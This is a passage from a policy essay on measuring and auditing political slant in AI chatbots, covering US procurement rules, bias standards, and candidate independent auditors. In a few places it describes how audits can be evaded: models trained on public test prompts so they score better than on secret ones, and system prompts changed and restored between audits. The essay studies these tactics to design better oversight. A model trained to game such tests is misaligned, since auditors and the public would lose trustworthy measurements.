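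The final clause partly addresses this because it requires only reasonable efforts and imposes duties on subcontractors only if they handle government data. But a model can still be slanted if its reseller doesn't know it is. An agency that buys through three intermediaries needs at least one that can obtain the developer's system prompt and test results. If none can, the agency should rely on its own tests.

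Critics outside the industry worry more about undefined terms. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. "Ideological content could mean very different things to different people," she told Will. For example, if a user asks about heatwaves and the model mentions climate change, one official could consider that helpful context and another could consider it unsolicited ideology.

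Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, considers the final clause much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but thinks that even a duty to prioritise accuracy and objectivity leaves an official some room "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to the principles and said it reflected how unworkable the requirement was. She added that the executive order still binds GSA, which limited what it could change.

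GSA's March draft shows how a government can put pressure on a developer's own policies. It would have barred systems from refusing to answer because of the contractor's or developer's discretionary policies. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* noted that this could conflict with the duty to be truthful, since developers often make models refuse questions they cannot answer reliably. GSA removed the provision in June.

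Shortly before that draft appeared, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* says the dispute concerned the Pentagon's demand to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes". The dispute was about limits on use, not political slant, but other developers could see from it how much business they might lose by refusing a federal demand.

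Such pressure could produce a hidden change. Suppose an official tells a developer that its model's answers on policing are too ideological, and the developer retrains the model it also offers to the public. The contract would not require the developer to tell the public, and if the developer believed the change had reduced bias, it would not have to notify the government either. Users of the public model would get different answers about policing without being told that a government had prompted the change. The developer could avoid this by changing only the instructions in the government's version.

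## Who could set an independent standard

A government that buys chatbots and can pressure their makers is poorly placed to judge the chatbots' political slant, and a developer scoring its own model is no better placed. An outside body could write a technical standard instead. Standards on AI bias already exist, but judging by their published scopes and drafts, none of the main ones sets a reference, metric or threshold for political slant as of late 2026. None of the obvious candidates to write such a standard is independent in every respect that matters.

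### What the existing standards on bias cover

ISO and IEC are international organisations whose members are national standards bodies. In October 2024 they published *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks*, a specification for systems that sort cases into categories, such as good and bad loan applications, or predict a number, such as a price. It does not cover text such as a chatbot's essay on immigration.

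The final draft required each organisation to choose its own tolerances before evaluating a system and to justify them in writing. Two companies could therefore choose very different tolerances and both comply. The tolerances also concern "functional correctness", which assumes that a correct answer exists, and people disagree about whether one does when values are contested.

Two rules in the draft would still suit a test of slant. One requires the criteria to be fixed in advance. Under the other, suppliers that withhold information relevant to bias must disclose how much they are withholding and explain why.

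An older ISO/IEC report describes ways to measure bias, especially in decisions people make with the help of AI. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations that write technical standards to support the EU's AI Act, published its European edition as *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023).

The engineering association IEEE (2025) published its *Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* in January 2025. It covers processes, such as how to choose the data for checking an algorithm and how to state the limits within which the algorithm is valid. According to the working group's summary for IEEE, the standard centres on a "Bias Profile" and aims to reduce bias that contributes to systemic inequality, which is a different kind of problem from a model slightly favouring one party's tax plan.

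A European draft of November 2026, prEN 18283, may come closest. According to the summary in the German standards institute DIN's listing, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), it includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification" of the system. This part of the definition works much like a declared policy. Unequal treatment of parties would count as bias if the developer's specification promises equal treatment, but this wording would not cover a slant that an operator deliberately specified. The European Commission requested the standard to support the AI Act's rules on data, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, so hidden political instructions are unlikely to be its main focus.

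American documents leave even more to the user. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* proposed a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own goals. For a separate standard on AI testing, NIST plans a general framework without recommending specific methods. Once ISO/IEC takes up that standard, NIST expects to have no more influence over the final text than a typical contributor. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

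Inexperience is only part of the explanation. Anyone who writes a standard on bias also has to choose how specific to make it. A general standard gives developers little guidance, while a detailed one may impose values that some societies do not share.

### What independence would require

A standard-setter can lose its independence through its funding even if its staff are honest. If six developers each volunteer a sixth of the budget, any of them can threaten to stop paying after a bad result. A compulsory levy removes that threat because developers must pay it whatever their scores. At one cent per $100 of revenue, companies that together earned $100 billion a year would pay $10 million a year.

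Appointments need similar protection. Suppose a board has nine members with nine-year terms, and one term ends each year. A government in office for four years would appoint four members, short of a majority, but one in office for eight years would appoint eight. Long terms therefore only delay a takeover unless several institutions share the appointments, including some that the governing party does not control.

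The body also needs access that a developer cannot withdraw, because evaluators who depend on a developer's permission have a reason to please it. They must be able to test the product that the public uses, with its hidden instructions and filters, and to query the old version alongside the new one after an update.

An evaluator's access to a developer's internal data is less useful to the public if the developer controls what the evaluator can publish. Suppose a developer shares data on how fast its models are improving, then redacts the most informative evidence from the evaluator's report because it could help competitors. The evaluator could still publish a critical conclusion, but readers would have to take much of it on trust.

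The same argument would be weaker for withholding a system prompt, because an instruction to go easy on a particular senator would hardly help a competitor build a better model. A fair rule might let the developer black out commercial details but not anything that affects political answers, and have a third person settle disputes over what can be blacked out.

The auditor would also need to keep its test questions secret, because developers can train on public ones, such as Anthropic's published prompt pairs. Suppose a model trained this way treats both prompts equally in 99 percent of the public pairs but only 85 percent of new ones. With 300 secret pairs, the margin of error on the lower figure would be about 4 points, so the auditor would easily notice the gap. But the operator of a commercial service receives every prompt, so a question is no longer secret once it has been asked. The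 auditor would have to send the questions from ordinary accounts and replace them regularly.

Finally, the body needs a procedure for appeals and corrections. Eleven days after releasing its test, Anthropic corrected the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28 to 35 percent. It recorded the change publicly, which is good practice. But it offered OpenAI and Meta, whose models had scored worst for even-handedness, no way to contest their results beyond rerunning the test themselves. People who did not carry out the test should hear appeals, and if an appeal reveals a faulty question, the auditor should rescore every model.

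### Broadcasting: impartiality without a fixed centre

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has regulated the political balance of television and radio since the early 2000s. Its Broadcasting Code requires "due impartiality" in news and in programmes on political controversies. "Due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, so broadcasters do not have to give every view equal time. Outside the news, they can also achieve balance over a series of linked programmes.

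Ofcom has no numerical scale and no official political centre. It judges each case in context and publishes its reasons, which guide later decisions. Elections are a partial exception, because broadcasters must then weigh each party's past or current support when deciding how much coverage to give it.

Broadcasters can take Ofcom to court. The Russian state channel RT did so and lost after Ofcom fined it £200,000 in 2019 for repeated breaches. GB News, a British channel with many conservative presenters, won its case in February 2025. The High Court quashed two findings against it over a programme hosted by the politician Jacob Rees-Mogg, because Ofcom had misapplied its rules on politicians who present the news. Ofcom then had to reconsider the rule, which is roughly how a successful appeal should lead to revision.

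Its appointments are a less encouraging precedent, because ministers choose the chair. In 2021 an interview panel rejected Paul Dacre, a former newspaper editor whom the prime minister was widely reported to favour. No rule prevented the government from restarting the competition, and it did so. Dacre eventually withdrew.

A chatbot standard could borrow the published reasons, the right of appeal and the idea that balance depends on context. It could also borrow the rule that British broadcasters must keep recordings of their programmes for several weeks, which lets Ofcom check a complaint against what was broadcast. If chatbot operators had to keep old versions of their systems available for a similar period, auditors could use them as references when testing for changes.

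Other parts of the system depend on everyone receiving the same programme. Viewers can complain about a one-sided interview, and Ofcom can watch the recording. A chatbot gives each user a different answer, and a small slant gives nobody an obvious reason to complain, so a regulator would have to sample answers itself. Balance over a series doesn't transfer well either, because it relies on the same viewer being able to watch both programmes. If a chatbot gives one user a left-leaning answer and another a right-leaning one, neither user sees both views.

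Ofcom can also fine broadcasters and revoke their licences. Chatbots don't need a licence in Britain or the United States, and a US government body with such powers over political speech would face the constitutional objection that ended the fairness doctrine.

### Accounting: one body writes the rules and others audit

In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) decides how companies must report their profits and debts. Separate audit firms check companies' accounts, and since 2002 another body has inspected those firms. FASB's seven members must give up their previous jobs, and a compulsory fee on listed companies pays for most of its work on standards.

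This separation helps with contested questions. An auditor who wrote the rules could adjust them to suit a client or catch an enemy. When somebody else writes them, the auditor has to apply the same rules to everyone, and critics can see whether an objectionable verdict came from the rule or from how the auditor applied it.

FASB's history also shows that a compulsory fee does not remove political pressure. In 1993 the board proposed that companies count employee share options as an expense, which would have reduced many technology firms' reported profits. The firms lobbied Congress, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the proposal. FASB then asked only for disclosure. It made the expense compulsory in 2004, after a wave of accounting scandals had changed the politics.

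The largest of those scandals, at the energy company Enron, exposed a conflict of interest in auditing. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other services. Congress responded by banning audit firms from selling many such services to the companies they audit. But companies still choose and pay their auditors, and AI developers that hire their own auditors will create the same conflict.

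Accounting also offers a way to handle competing baselines. Under international rules, a company may value its buildings at cost or at a current valuation if it applies the method consistently and discloses which one it used, so readers can allow for the difference. A report on a chatbot could likewise give the chatbot's distance from public opinion and from the midpoint between parties, and label both.

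The analogy fails in two respects. First, when accountants disagree about an asset's value, its eventual sale price resolves the disagreement, but no later event reveals how left-wing an answer on abortion was. Second, accounts cover a fixed period that auditors can examine afterwards, whereas an operator can change a system prompt and restore it within hours. An annual audit of slant would miss most hidden changes unless the operator kept a reliable change log.

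### How the candidates compare

The table applies the six conditions to the candidates as they usually work today. The ratings are judgements, and individual organisations will differ.

| Candidate | Funding free of those tested | No single party or government controls appointments | Guaranteed access | Freedom to publish | Protected questions | Appeal and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
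| Developers sharing a test | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Technical standards bodies | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Government institutes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Universities | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Non-profit evaluators and hired auditors | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| News organisations | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
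| Balanced citizens' panels | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

The candidates that are freest to publish have no guaranteed access, and the only ones with full access are the developers.

Developers could start soonest. Anthropic has called for a shared standard and wants to create one with other companies. If every developer used Anthropic's published test, buyers could at least compare the scores. But developers would be choosing a test for their own products, and small choices in its design have large effects on the results. Anthropic acknowledges that the more aspects of even-handedness a test covers, the fewer models will pass. If a model met each of five independent requirements 95 percent of the time, it would meet all five only 77 percent of the time. Developers would be tempted to include only as many requirements as their current models can meet.

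Developers also face political pressure. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* reports that technology companies were adjusting their policies to placate Republican critics even before President Trump's order on "woke AI". If developers agreed on a standard among themselves, it could therefore shift towards whichever party was in power, and all of them would shift with it.

Standards bodies have the best procedures for hearing objections. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a public enquiry open to all national members and interested groups. Europe's trade union confederation commented on the bias standard through a consultation. But under a temporary measure to speed up AI standards, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well, and leave the comments for the next version.

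Companies have a strong interest in these committees and can more easily afford to send experts to years of meetings than a small charity can. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, supports wider participation but doubts that it would supply the political and legal guidance that AI standards need. A committee of engineers has no particular authority to decide how far a chatbot may lean to one side on abortion. It is better suited to technical matters, such as how many answers a test needs, what false alarm rate is acceptable and how an auditor should store the results.

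Government institutes have stable budgets, technical staff and more power than anyone else to obtain access, but they answer to politicians. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* describes the laboratory as a "neutral convener", but its mission includes expanding American pre-eminence in AI. According to the notice now attached to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the White House has told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion. Whether or not those references belonged there, an institute that must edit its guidance when the government changes cannot credibly define neutrality.

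Governments may also choose not to publish their methods. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that after officials finished a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models in the summer of 2026, the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the framework. Government testing is most useful where the government has no stake in the result. The US government has a stake in CAISI's tests of Chinese state narratives and in any test of how American models describe the president.

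University researchers developed many of the published methods, and they can usually publish without anyone's permission. Stanford HAI has called for more research on which approximations of neutrality are feasible and which users value. But developers give some laboratories grants or free computing, and governments can cut research funding. Rozado adds that academics lean left of centre on average, which would give conservatives a reason to distrust a standard written by professors alone. Repeating the same test every week for ten years would also do little for an academic's career, even though the monitoring is valuable.

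Rozado calls leaving neutrality to developers alone "suboptimal" and proposes that independent organisations monitor political bias continuously. Non-profit evaluators are the nearest existing equivalent. They specialise in testing, can keep their questions secret and do not have to find something new each time. Their main conflict of interest is that they need developers' goodwill to get access, since a company that dislikes one report can decline to take part in the next.

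Six AI companies signed an agreement with the White House in September to hire outside auditors, but the audits probably won't cover political slant. As Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the agreement calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and oversight by a committee of the board. The risks it names are mainly cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. The controls must also monitor "alignment", which an ambitious auditor could interpret as covering a secret political instruction. But the auditor's task is to check the company's existing controls, and that wouldn't include political slant if the company has no controls for it.

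The timetable is also odd. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies will hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. As in accounting, the companies will choose and pay their auditors, but here they will also write the standards that the auditors apply.

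News organisations can test chatbots without anyone's permission. The *Times* found the shift in Grok's answers, and the *Post*'s test provoked a public argument about method within weeks, which few academic papers achieve. But news organisations have commercial ties to the industry. *The New York Times* has sued OpenAI over copyright, while the *Post* has a licensing agreement with OpenAI and belongs to Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. None of this shows that either paper distorted its results. Editors also prefer striking findings, so a newspaper that tested a chatbot every month might well report only the surprising results.

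Citizens' panels have the best claim to decide questions of value, because a panel balanced across parties includes people who disagree. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens considered one such question and recommended in 2017 that the country relax its ban on abortion. In a referendum the following year, 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the ban from the constitution. Some evidence also suggests that mixed groups can rate slant consistently. The company AllSides rates American news outlets partly through politically mixed panels. Across about a million articles from 48 outlets, its ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with Rozado's measure of partisan language, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

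But panels can't run statistical tests, and they depend heavily on whoever organises them. The organiser words the questions, chooses the experts who brief the members, and decides whether people who support neither main party get a third of the seats or none. A panel of 100 is also too small to serve as an opinion poll, since its margin of error is about 10 points.

### Dividing the work

No candidate meets all the conditions, so dividing the job may be better than searching for one trustworthy institution. One body would measure whether a chatbot's answers had changed. Another would publish how far those answers are from several baselines, and a representative panel would set limits in advance.

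For example, suppose a chatbot favoured a carbon tax in 52 percent of its answers in March and 60 percent in April. With 3,000 answers from each version, the first body could report a rise of 8 points, with a margin of error of 2.5 points either way, without needing an opinion on carbon taxes.

The second body would then compare both versions with its baselines. If 55 percent of the public supported the tax, the chatbot had gone from 3 points less favourable than the public to 5 points more favourable. If 70 percent of economists supported it, the chatbot had gone from 18 points less favourable than the economists to 10. The new version would be further from the public but closer to the economists, and the body would report both results without choosing between them.

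Before any of this, the panel would have set two rules. Operators must announce any change of more than 5 points on a political topic, and nobody may call a model slanted on a topic unless it is more than 15 points from every baseline in the same direction. An operator that had kept quiet about the April change would have broken the first rule, since even the low end of the estimate is 5.5 points, but the panel would not have found the model slanted.

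The panel's voting rule can decide whether a limit passes. Suppose the panel has 40 Democrats, 40 Republicans and 40 independents, and a proposed limit wins the votes of 38 Democrats, 34 independents and 15 Republicans. That is 73 percent of the panel but only 38 percent of the Republicans, so the limit would fail under a rule that required a majority in each group. Such a rule protects the minority but lets any group block every proposal. To keep a deadlock from abolishing existing limits, they could stay in force until the groups agreed on new ones. Other countries would need their own panels, with different parties.

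The most plausible arrangement divides the work among the candidates according to their strengths. A standards body could write the protocol for the change test, and a non-profit evaluator could run it. A group of universities could publish the comparisons with baselines, and news organisations could repeat some of the tests as a check. A legislature could guarantee the access and impose the levy without control over the questions. Developers could propose corrections but not approve results. Attestation would help the evaluator confirm that it had tested the version the public uses.

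Dividing the work among three bodies makes capture harder, because a government that controlled the panel could loosen the limits but could not hide an 8-point shift. Capture would still be possible, for example if all three bodies shared one annual budget, because whoever controlled it could influence them all. Whoever chooses the topics also has a lot of power, since an evaluator that never asks about policing will never find a change there. To share that power, the panel could choose some topics, the parties could each nominate a few, and the evaluator could draw the rest at random from subjects in the news.

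If a publisher releases several baselines, a developer can advertise only the one that makes its model look best. The publisher could require anyone who uses its name to quote all the results together, much as companies are not allowed to publish their profits without their debts.

Three bodies would also be slower than one, and Grok's worst version lasted only 16 hours. The evaluator should therefore be able to publish a confirmed change immediately, without waiting for the other two. Even if the panel was still arguing about abortion, the public would learn when the chatbot's answers on abortion had changed and by how much.
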